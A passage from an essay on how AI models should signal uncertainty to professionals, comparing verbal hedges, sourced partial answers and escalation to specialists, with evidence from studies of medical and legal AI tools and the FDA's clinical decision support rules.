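For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to place the hedges, which no developer could do in practice. For the last row, they used the model's own uncertainty. Compared with the description alone, acceptance then fell more on right moves than on wrong ones, although neither drop was statistically significant. For the moves in this experiment, the model's confidence predicted whether a move was right no better than chance.

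When the model hedged a correct move, acceptance of that move fell from 87% to 49%. When it failed to hedge a mistake, acceptance was 62%, compared with 56% when it used no hedges. That difference could easily be chance, but it suggests a real danger that readers will take a model's unhedged answers as safe once it hedges others.

The plain description helped a good deal even though it expressed no doubt. If the answer shows which kidney measurement the model used and how it got from there to half the usual dose, the generalist may spot a mistake that the model didn't detect.

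### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early experiment on hedging in words, tested 404 online workers on eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

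First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. In an exploratory analysis, the gain appeared to come from participants accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges can't have helped by marking the answers that were more likely to be wrong. They may have helped by making people check, since participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Participants were also almost as accurate on the answers without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%), which suggests that they had become more careful with the system as a whole. But people with no AI, who nearly always searched for themselves, also got 74% right.

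A hedge can therefore pass the test either by tracking the model's errors or by prompting the reader to check a source that would reveal them. The litigator can read the cases that the model cites and the generalist can read the labelling, but there may be no source to check on the clotting disorder. An experiment with eight questions can't show whether a doctor would still check after her five-hundredth "I'm not sure". Participants who saw the first-person hedges were already less willing to use the system again.

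### What reaches the reader

A model's internal confidence may indicate fairly well which of its answers are doubtful, even when its readers can't tell. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 or 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

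The researchers then looked at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Readers were better at judging whether these answers were correct, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so even if they realised an answer was doubtful, they had no better one to give. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time.

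Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with numerical confidence scores in 2020. According to Poelitz and colleagues, people in that study relied more on recommendations with high scores, but their decisions didn't improve because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the model. The clotting disorder is likewise hard for both the generalist and the model, so a hedge on that part of the dose helps her only if it leads her to somebody with more expertise than either.

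### Marking the doubtful part

Marking the claim in doubt looks like the best of the four kinds, but the evidence for it is mixed. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model, half of them wrong. None of the participants had a medical job. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

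- one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score
- colour on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Without any marks, participants accepted 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. The figures were 77% and 55% with a single score, 82% and 52% with the diagram, and 89% and 57% with coloured words. None of the formats made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and none made their final answers more accurate. The coloured words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI.

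The diagram also reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without marks. They searched more often when the answer was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so they may have used the scores to decide where to look. But if first-person hedges work by sending people to other sources, a display that people treat as a substitute for those sources could undo the benefit, and the generalist might feel that looking at the chart was enough to check the dose.

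The choice of signal may explain part of the failure. A word's probability partly reflects how predictable the wording is. A model could assign nearly all its probability to halving the dose but split it between "half" and "50%", and the colour would then mark a word that needs no checking. The other two formats used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select these estimates for accuracy, because they wanted to show people what current systems produce.

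These marks also gave the reader little idea of what to do next. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with marks that identify a doubtful passage, explain the concern and offer ways to respond. With the fuller marks, 18 participants checked a long answer more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the task less demanding. The sample was small, and the participants were only checking text, with no patient or client affected by the result. Still, the finding fits the clotting disorder example, where the useful part of the hedge is that the model found no data and that a haematologist might know.

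### Disclaimers and tone

A standing disclaimer is less likely to help much. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% of participants would seek a second opinion when the advice had a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 89% when it had none. A tentative tone made little difference to how confident the chatbot sounded. One tentative reply about a rash scored 5.7 out of 7 for confidence, while another reply about a rash, meant to sound confident, scored 4.8.

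The survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the scenarios also differed in accuracy and tone and everyone saw them in the same order. In one scenario, the chatbot said heartburn was never dangerous and then added a disclaimer. Although 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, 77% had also recognised that the advice was inaccurate, so the disclaimer may have had no effect.

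### Would professionals react differently?

None of these experiments tested professionals on hedged answers in their own field. Denecke and Gabarron did not record their participants' occupations, and the others mostly recruited members of the public and gave them questions they were unlikely to be able to answer alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did test 46 physicians, but with citations instead of hedges.

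An accountable expert might benefit more from a hedge than the lay participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did. She often has a reasonable answer of her own to fall back on, which they lacked, and she knows whom to ask. But doctors and lawyers read cautious language all day and may have learned to skip it. Doubt alone may not change what they do either, as the study by Choudhury and colleagues suggested. The lay results are a reason to test hedges on professionals before relying on them, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be.

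### Whom the hedge protects

A sceptic could object that hedges mainly serve the speaker. If every answer comes with advice to check it with a qualified professional, the developer can point to the warning whenever something goes wrong, but the user learns nothing from it about the particular answer she received.

The hedge might leave her worse off. Suppose the generalist gives the dose the model recommended, the patient bleeds, and his lawyer obtains the conversation, which includes a warning to verify the dose. The lawyer asks why she ignored it. She can truthfully answer that the same warning appeared under every reply, including those about ordinary doses, and that obeying it would have meant ringing a specialist dozens of times a day. A jury might not accept this, and the developer could cite the same warning in its defence.

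The standing disclaimer is hard to defend against this objection, but she can act on a specific hedge. If the model marks the adjustment for the clotting disorder as a guess, she can ring the haematologist about that one point. She can then write in the notes that the kidney adjustment followed the labelling, that the model had no data on the disorder, and that the haematologist advised a particular dose at 2.40 in the morning.

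If a clinician ignored a specific hedge, it would count against her more heavily than a generic one, since she could not argue that it was routine. That seems fair if she could have asked somebody. If nobody was available, the record would show that she knew about the uncertainty and had to treat the patient anyway. An honest account of the model's limits could also help her with a jury, as the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed study. Those mock jurors, however, were judging a missed bleed, not a decision to go ahead despite a warning.

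One way to tell whom a hedge serves is to check whether the model ever leaves it out. If the model hedges on the dose for an ordinary patient as well as an unusual one, the hedge can't help a clinician decide which doses to check.

### Words or numbers

There are good arguments for OpenAI's October 2025 default of expressing uncertainty in words unless someone asks for a percentage. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people preferred words and found them more intuitive, and in which even experts often misread numbers. Models' percentages can also be badly wrong, as the overconfident forecasting model showed. A precise figure can look like a measurement when it is closer to an impression.

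Readers also disagree about what hedging phrases mean, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 84% of answers introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% of those introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages listed for these phrases are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each, so small differences mean little. The 32-point gap between "pretty confident" and "pretty sure" is harder to dismiss, and many writers would use those two phrases interchangeably. If a model switches between them for variety, it may change what a doctor does even though the wording reflects no difference in confidence.

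How much people rely on an AI's answer can also depend on the language it is written in. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and tested them in both that language and English. For each trivia question, participants saw the beginning of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Hedges also reduced reliance less in Japanese, where people use them more routinely. A developer that has tested its wording only on English speakers therefore can't assume that a doctor in Osaka will read the same amount of doubt into a translation.

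Rathi and colleagues also point to a tendency for people to rely on plain replies, with no expression of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. A dose stated plainly may sound as certain as one stated emphatically.

Professionals have particular reasons to want an AI's confidence stated as a number, which they can compare with a threshold. A doctor is used to tests with known false-positive rates, and an auditor decides in advance how much risk of missing an error she can accept. If a generalist doctor thinks she has a 70% chance of finding the right dose alone, an answer marked "55% confident" gives her a reason not to follow it, whereas "fairly confident" leaves her guessing whether she or the model is more likely to be right.

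A hospital can also use numbers to catch a model that overstates its confidence. It can collect the answers that the model marked at 80% and count how many were right, but it can't do this for "fairly sure" until somebody decides what the phrase means. The generalist can rarely do this count herself, because she may never learn whether a particular dose was the best one. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people were influenced more by the accuracy they had observed than by the model's stated confidence, so she may well trust the figures more if the hospital shows her the results. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities could help developers train the model to give better ones.

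The model should still give a reason with a percentage, because the figure alone doesn't show whether the law is unsettled or the model's search found too little. It could tell the litigator that it estimates about a 60% chance that the new statute doesn't apply, because two trial courts have disagreed and no appeal court has ruled. She would then know to prepare both arguments instead of searching further.

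Under OpenAI's default, a developer can ask for confidence percentages on behalf of its users. A prescribing software company could run the model on a hospital's past cases and check whether the model's stated confidence matches how often its doses agree with those that specialists chose. It could then show doctors the percentages only for the kinds of question where they match.

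## Giving a partial answer with sources

A partial answer with sources gives the professional a source she can open for each claim, clearly separates what the sources contain from what the model infers, and lists what remains unresolved. She can then check the claims against documents that the model did not write, whereas a hedged answer still requires her to trust the model's estimate of its own reliability.

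### Two replies to the litigator

Suppose the model has found the new statute and two trial court decisions that disagree about it. A full answer with links added might read:

> The statute does not apply to conduct that took place before it came into force (links to the statute and to one of the decisions).

Both links work, and the decision supports the sentence. But the statute contains nothing about earlier conduct, and the reply leaves out the decision that went the other way. The litigator could open both links, find nothing false, and first learn of the other decision from her opponent's brief.

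A sourced partial answer would look more like this:

> The statute "applies to claims filed on or after 1 March" but does not mention when the conduct took place. One trial court held that such a claim can cover earlier conduct (paragraph 31), but another held that it cannot, because the legislature had not clearly provided for it (paragraph 18). I infer that the second decision is closer to your case if your client's conduct had ended by 1 March. I found no appeal court decision, and I don't know whether either decision is under appeal. I searched reported cases up to yesterday, but not unreported cases or the legislative debates.

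This reply claims less, but she can check it by reading one section and two paragraphs. The model can include its inference because she has both judgments and knows how to compare them with her client's case. In the dosing case, the model should leave out its guess about the clotting disorder because the generalist cannot check it.

### How retrieval works

Most products that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a library of documents and passes what it finds to the model before the model answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare it to letting the model answer with the book open. For the litigator, it would work roughly like this:

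1. The developer cuts statutes and judgments into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When she asks her question, the system converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The system adds those passages to her question and instructs the model to answer from them.
4. The model writes a reply and cites the passages it used.

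Some systems check the results and search again. CORA, a dermatology system built by Chanda and colleagues, checks after each search whether it has enough evidence. If not, it lists what is missing and rewrites the search, for up to three rounds. It rated its evidence sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions (45%). A developer could add those notes about missing evidence to the list of open points.

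### Where retrieval fails

The search may find the wrong document. In law, a passage can closely match the question but come from another state, or from a case that a higher court has since overruled. When Magesh and colleagues tested the research tool Lexis+ AI, it gave a legal standard for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. In medicine, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on whether poison ivy is contagious that returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. A small model then used those passages in its answer.

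The model may have the right document and still misread it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found that some tools misinterpreted exceptions in statutes and confused related legal concepts.

A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. GPT-4o told a user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study in which participants had taken 400 mg. The study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safest.

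Finally, the model may invent the source or part of it. When Magesh and colleagues tested the Westlaw research tool, it cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

Courts have punished lawyers mostly for citing invented sources, but an expert can catch these most easily because she only has to look for the source. To catch the ibuprofen error, she would have to read the study and notice that something is missing from it. An overruled judgment is even harder to catch, because its text has not changed since it was good law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging legal answers by whether the cited authority supports the specific claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. If a tool stops inventing cases but still fails this test, its users are less likely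 to find the errors that remain.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal queries to commercial tools in 2024. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal library. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries, meaning it either refused to answer or didn't cite proper support.

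LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link can be perfectly genuine while the sentence next to it is false.

Afane and colleagues ran a larger test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food benefits from someone's unemployment payments. The researchers compared the tools' answers with a survey that government lawyers had spent months compiling.

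| Tool | Answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions the tool found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool for statutes | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the lawyers' survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. On the food benefits question, for example, it answered yes for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the state's law. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions and left Alabama, which does have such a law, off its list. A lawyer would probably take that omission to mean "no". If the tool had listed Alabama under "nothing found", she would have known to check.

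The comparison isn't entirely fair to the commercial tools. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, and they corrected only STARA's score for provisions that the government lawyers had missed. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. But STARA did find five states with self-employment programmes or laws that the lawyers' official survey had missed, so a trusted reference that a professional uses to check a model may sometimes be wrong.

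Newer models don't necessarily cite better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. None of these figures should be taken as any product's current error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that independent tests of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks.

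### Error rates of medical tools

Kim and colleagues examined how a medical question-answering system handled evidence at each step. For 100 patients' questions and 100 exam-style cases, they listed the facts that an adequate answer had to include. Eighteen medical experts then judged the evidence the system found, the sources the models cited and the answers the models wrote.

Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the passages did. About 89% of GPT-4o's references came from retrieved passages, but fewer than half of the passages it cited were relevant. The other 11% came from memory, and when the researchers checked a sample of these, they could not confirm that 13% existed. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, supplied about a third of its references from memory, and the researchers could not confirm 77% of the ones they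 checked.

Retrieval also made some answers worse. GPT-4o's share of factually correct replies fell from 68% to 62%. The newer GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and 5 points on published clinical cases. Better searching and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of that loss, but GPT-5.4 still scored about a point lower than without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already been trained on most of what is in textbooks, so retrieved passages add little and can make their answers worse. Retrieval should help more with new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or the patient's record, which tests rarely cover. In the NOHARM study, clinical tools that searched medical references had the lowest rates of severe harm, so a well-built search may do better. However, that comparison can't separate the effect of the search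 from that of the rest of the product.

A model that gives only sourced claims will also sometimes leave out something true and important. When the search found no support for a required fact, both models included it less often than they had without retrieval. The risk of such omissions is a good reason to make the model list what it has left out.

An accountable expert might still accept slightly lower accuracy in return for sources, because she can use them to catch errors. Suppose sources lower the model's accuracy from 80% to 79% but raise the share of errors she catches from 50% to 80%. If a right answer scores 1, an uncaught wrong one scores −9 and checking subtracts 0.1, the expected value of an answer rises from −0.20 to +0.31. But if the sources reassure her and she catches only 35% of the errors, it falls to −0.54. The value of giving sources therefore depends heavily on how professionals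 respond to them.

### The CORA study

In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues reported the most direct evidence on this. They tested 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, the physician then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with sentences on the topic highlighted. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own.

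The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians and fell for one. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate was 64.6%, so the physicians were not just following the AI.

Both rates changed a great deal with how the physicians judged the citations:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
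|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer (adoption) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept her own right answer (resistance) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had the passage in front of them and had just rated it.

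The researchers did not assign this support at random, so the table doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already partly persuaded may have judged the passages more generously. Questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. The resistance figures are based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether removing the citations would have helped. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from people looking at the question a second time.

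The physicians' trust in supported answers was also quite reasonable. In the 219 decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, CORA was right 84% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 67% when none did. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of these decisions. Switching to CORA's answer only when a source seemed to support it would have given them 146. Always switching would have given them 171, but they would have lost all 48 of the answers they had right and CORA had wrong. Supportive-looking passages didn't separate CORA's right answers from its wrong ones well enough, and this was more of a problem than the physicians' gullibility.

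The study probably overstates the benefit of citations in one respect, because participants had to judge every passage before they could continue, while a generalist at three in the morning can skip the links. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

Sources are useful when they help the expert find errors, but a source that only looks like proof does harm. If the AI writes "halve the dose for the kidneys" and links to the labelling, the generalist can check that advice. If the AI also guesses at an adjustment for the clotting disorder, putting the same link beside the final dose would make the guess look equally well supported.

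### Forms that might favour checking

The model could quote the decisive passage instead of linking to a whole document. Quoting saves the expert time, but CORA's physicians already had highlighted passages, so it is unlikely to be enough on its own. The model should also state what the passage leaves out, for example "this section covers kidney function and does not mention clotting disorders". Chanda and colleagues propose marking whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same subject, warning the expert when the search went badly, and requiring an explicit check before she changes her answer.

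Showing contrary sources would have protected the litigator from the one-sided reply. The model has to look for them deliberately, because a search based on its first guess tends to find support for that guess. In one case Kim and colleagues examined, a model suspected that a child had parvovirus and searched on that basis. It never found the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child actually had. A second search on the assumption that the first answer was wrong might have found it.

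The model could also state what would change its answer. For the litigator, this might be an appeal court ruling or proof that her client's conduct continued after 1 March.

Products are beginning to add such features. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries of witness testimony will contain errors, and tries to show lawyers the omissions and unsupported claims. In July, OpenEvidence (2026), which runs a medical search tool for doctors, announced a feature that grades the strength of the evidence cited under each answer. The feature uses GRADE, a standard framework for rating medical evidence, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). That should help a doctor tell a large trial from a single case report. But a high grade could mislead the generalist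 if the trial behind it excluded patients with her patient's clotting disorder.

A developer could also have another model check the citations before the expert sees them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this in *Who Checks the Citations?* on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, after inserting errors into them. GPT-5, working through each excerpt in about 15 steps, caught 84% of the errors. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. All the models performed poorly on the subtler errors, which a busy lawyer is most likely to miss.

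### The American rule on independent review

American law gives developers of medical software a reason to show their sources. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that recommends treatment can count as one. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals has been exempt if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in its current version of 29 January:

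1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct her.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

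The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also show which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the condition in other ways.

A tool that gave the generalist a dose would have trouble qualifying. Software that tells a professional to give a specific treatment fails the third condition, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software used for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The National Law Review notes that the FDA could regard many situations in health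 care as time-critical. Treating a patient who needs a blood thinner tonight may well be one of them.

How the rule applies to generative AI is still unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that would rate the risk of such software by how strongly it steers the user and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), and formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the paper drew hundreds of comments. For now, developers have to work from the January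 guidance.

### Is a list of links enough?

For a simple claim, a link may be all the professional needs. When software warns that two drugs interact, the FDA recommends that it link directly to an up-to-date source, such as the drug's labelling, where she can confirm the warning in a minute.

The FDA expects more when a recommendation draws on several studies. Two of its examples involve software that ranks treatments using a database of clinical studies. The version for cancer drugs qualifies for the exemption. It explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each one and identifies those that best match the patient. The version for depression does not qualify, because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the closest matches. Adding links to the reports would fix only the first fault, because a doctor with forty links can't realistically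 review the basis for the advice without knowing which studies included patients like hers.

Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own results. They cite the FDA's guidance and argue that citations alone do not make a reply verifiable, because someone still has to check whether the evidence supports it.

Even a reply that follows all of the FDA's recommendations might not achieve the law's purpose. The legal condition depends on whether the developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of a recommendation. Congress hoped that professionals who could do this wouldn't rely primarily on the software. The physicians in CORA read the cited passages and still gave up most of their right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA mentions automation bias and notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. Those tests should include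 wrong answers with real, relevant-looking sources, because doctors who reject unsupported answers may still accept wrong ones that appear to be supported.

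## Escalating to someone better placed

A sourced partial answer still leaves the generalist without a dose, because no source covers the clotting disorder. A haematologist who has treated such patients may know what to give. The model can't supply that experience, but it can help the generalist reach the haematologist quickly and ask the right question.

When an AI escalates a question, it has to tell the professional who should decide, what that person needs to know and how soon they have to decide. Saying only "I can't advise on this, please consult a specialist" is a refusal, because it leaves out these details.

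### Who can take the question

In the dosing case, a specialist colleague is most likely to have the missing knowledge. A supervisor may know no more about the disorder than the generalist, but can approve a risky choice, such as delaying treatment, and find someone to cover the ward meanwhile. At a law firm, the supervising partner could decide whether the litigator's brief should rest on one reading of the statute or argue both.

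The operator, meaning the hospital or company that runs the product, may employ its own reviewers. They see questions from many users, so they can notice when the model repeats a mistake and have it fixed, but they usually know less about the patient than the person asking does.

A second model replies within seconds at any hour. It may catch an arithmetic error or find a source the first model missed, but it adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes.

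### A referral she can send

For the generalist, the model could draft this message:

> To the haematologist on call: please reply by 3.15 a.m. My patient has a new clot and needs a blood thinner. He weighs 61 kg, his kidney clearance is 22 ml/min and falling, and he has a rare clotting disorder. I attach his clotting results and drug chart. The labelled dose for his kidney function is half the usual dose, but I found no data on the disorder. How much further should I reduce the dose, or would you use another drug? The first dose is due at 3.30. I am holding it until you reply, and checking every half hour for bleeding and signs that the clot is spreading. If I can't reach you by 3.15, I will ring the regional clotting centre.

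She can check every fact in the draft against the chart before she sends it. The draft leaves out the model's guess of a third of the usual dose, because the haematologist might anchor on it. But it could reasonably include more. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system by Strong and colleagues in which a language model hands uncertain cases to a person along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. That saves the reader time but could also steer her judgment.

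What the AI passes on should also depend on who receives it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) points out that experts benefit differently from the same information, so a system should choose the person and the information together. A pharmacist could make good use of the kidney figures alone, while the haematologist needs the clotting results.

The interim plan is also an answer and can be wrong. Holding the dose is a treatment decision, because the clot may grow in the meantime. If the model has no good basis for an interim plan, it should leave that line blank for the generalist and tell her why.

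### When the user is the professional

Since telling a doctor to see a doctor adds nothing, a useful referral has to be narrower than her own qualification.

When the person asking is already a specialist, the AI may need to suggest a subspecialist. A generalist asking about a blood disorder needs a haematologist, but a haematologist asking the same question would need a colleague who runs a clinic for that disorder, perhaps at another hospital.

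Lawyers often lack knowledge of a particular jurisdiction. A litigator dealing with another state's statute needs someone who practises there. If the statute is from her own state, the model could suggest the lawyers who argued the two conflicting trial decisions. They have already researched the point and probably know whether either decision is under appeal, and their names are usually in the judgments.

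If a blood test can show how strongly the drug is acting in this patient, the model should recommend it, because the result may be more useful than another opinion.

The user may also be the best-placed person available. If she runs the clinic for this disorder, the model should tell her that it knows of nobody better to ask and give her whatever it has found. Sending her to a general haematologist would waste an hour and might get her a worse answer than her own.

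### When a question is worth passing on

Computer scientists study this choice under the name learning to defer. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, a system either makes a prediction itself or passes the case to an expert, and each option has a cost that depends on the case. Passing it on is better when

h + c < m

Here m is the model's chance of being wrong on this case, h is the human's, and c is the burden of taking the human's time and of any delay. All three are in units of the harm one wrong dose does.

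Suppose that consulting anyone costs 0.05, and that the chances of error are as follows. The figures are invented.

| Who decides | Expected cost, ordinary patient | Expected cost, patient with the clotting disorder |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Her supervisor, a senior generalist | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 |
| The haematologist | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

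The model should answer the ordinary question itself and pass the other one to the haematologist, which reduces the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.15.

Suppose the system has only each person's average error rate. Nine in ten of the supervisor's questions concern ordinary patients, so his average is 5.8%. The system adds 0.05, gets 0.108, and sends him the patient with the clotting disorder. The true figure is 0.45, which is 1.5 times the figure for letting the model decide. The haematologist's average could be worse than the supervisor's because people ring her about the hard cases. If four-fifths of her calls concern rare disorders, it is 8.4%. A system that compared averages would therefore pick the wrong person.

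*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler rule that ignores the human's errors. The model escalates whenever its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the harm from escalating to the harm from an error. With the figures above, the threshold is 95%. The rule works there because the paper defines the right answer as whatever the human would choose. But a haematologist can be wrong about a dose, and allowing for her 10% error rate lowers the threshold to 85%. A model with a 90% chance of being right should therefore not wake her.

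The same study found that models differ widely in when they escalate. The researchers gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once that accuracy passed about 53%, but GPT-5-nano, from the same company, only above 91%. Without that information, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations tested. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, while a small Qwen model barely changed. These were small or older models doing tasks unlike the generalist's, but a hospital would still have to measure its own model's threshold before relying on it.

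### CoDoC

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, which appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it is added to an existing imaging model that gives each scan a confidence score. The researchers used the scores, clinicians' decisions and true diagnoses from past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians were more likely to be right at each score. CoDoC sends a new scan to the clinicians when its score falls in a range where they did better. It therefore compares error rates for similar cases, but judges similarity only by the score.

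On past mammograms from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard procedure, in which two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. It detected as many cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial X-ray systems. With the other two, no way of deferring based on the score could have helped significantly.

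These results came from replaying old records. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a later prospective study of a related approach, in which AI excluded low-risk mammograms and left radiologists about a third to read. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the number of women called back for more tests rose by nearly as much. The share of those women who had cancer held steady, so the extra recalls were not all false alarms.

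The method is hard to apply to the generalist's question. For the British test, Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on 60,755 cases, 1,198 of them with confirmed cancer. No hospital has thousands of past patients with failing kidneys and this clotting disorder, let alone a record of the right dose for each. For rare questions, someone will have to estimate the error rates by judgment.

### Systems in which a physician approves

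More recent systems avoid the choice by sending every case to a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested one based on AMIE, Google's medical conversation system. The AI interviewed the patient without giving individual advice, then drafted a case note and a message with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician could edit both before approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The physician remained accountable for the decision.

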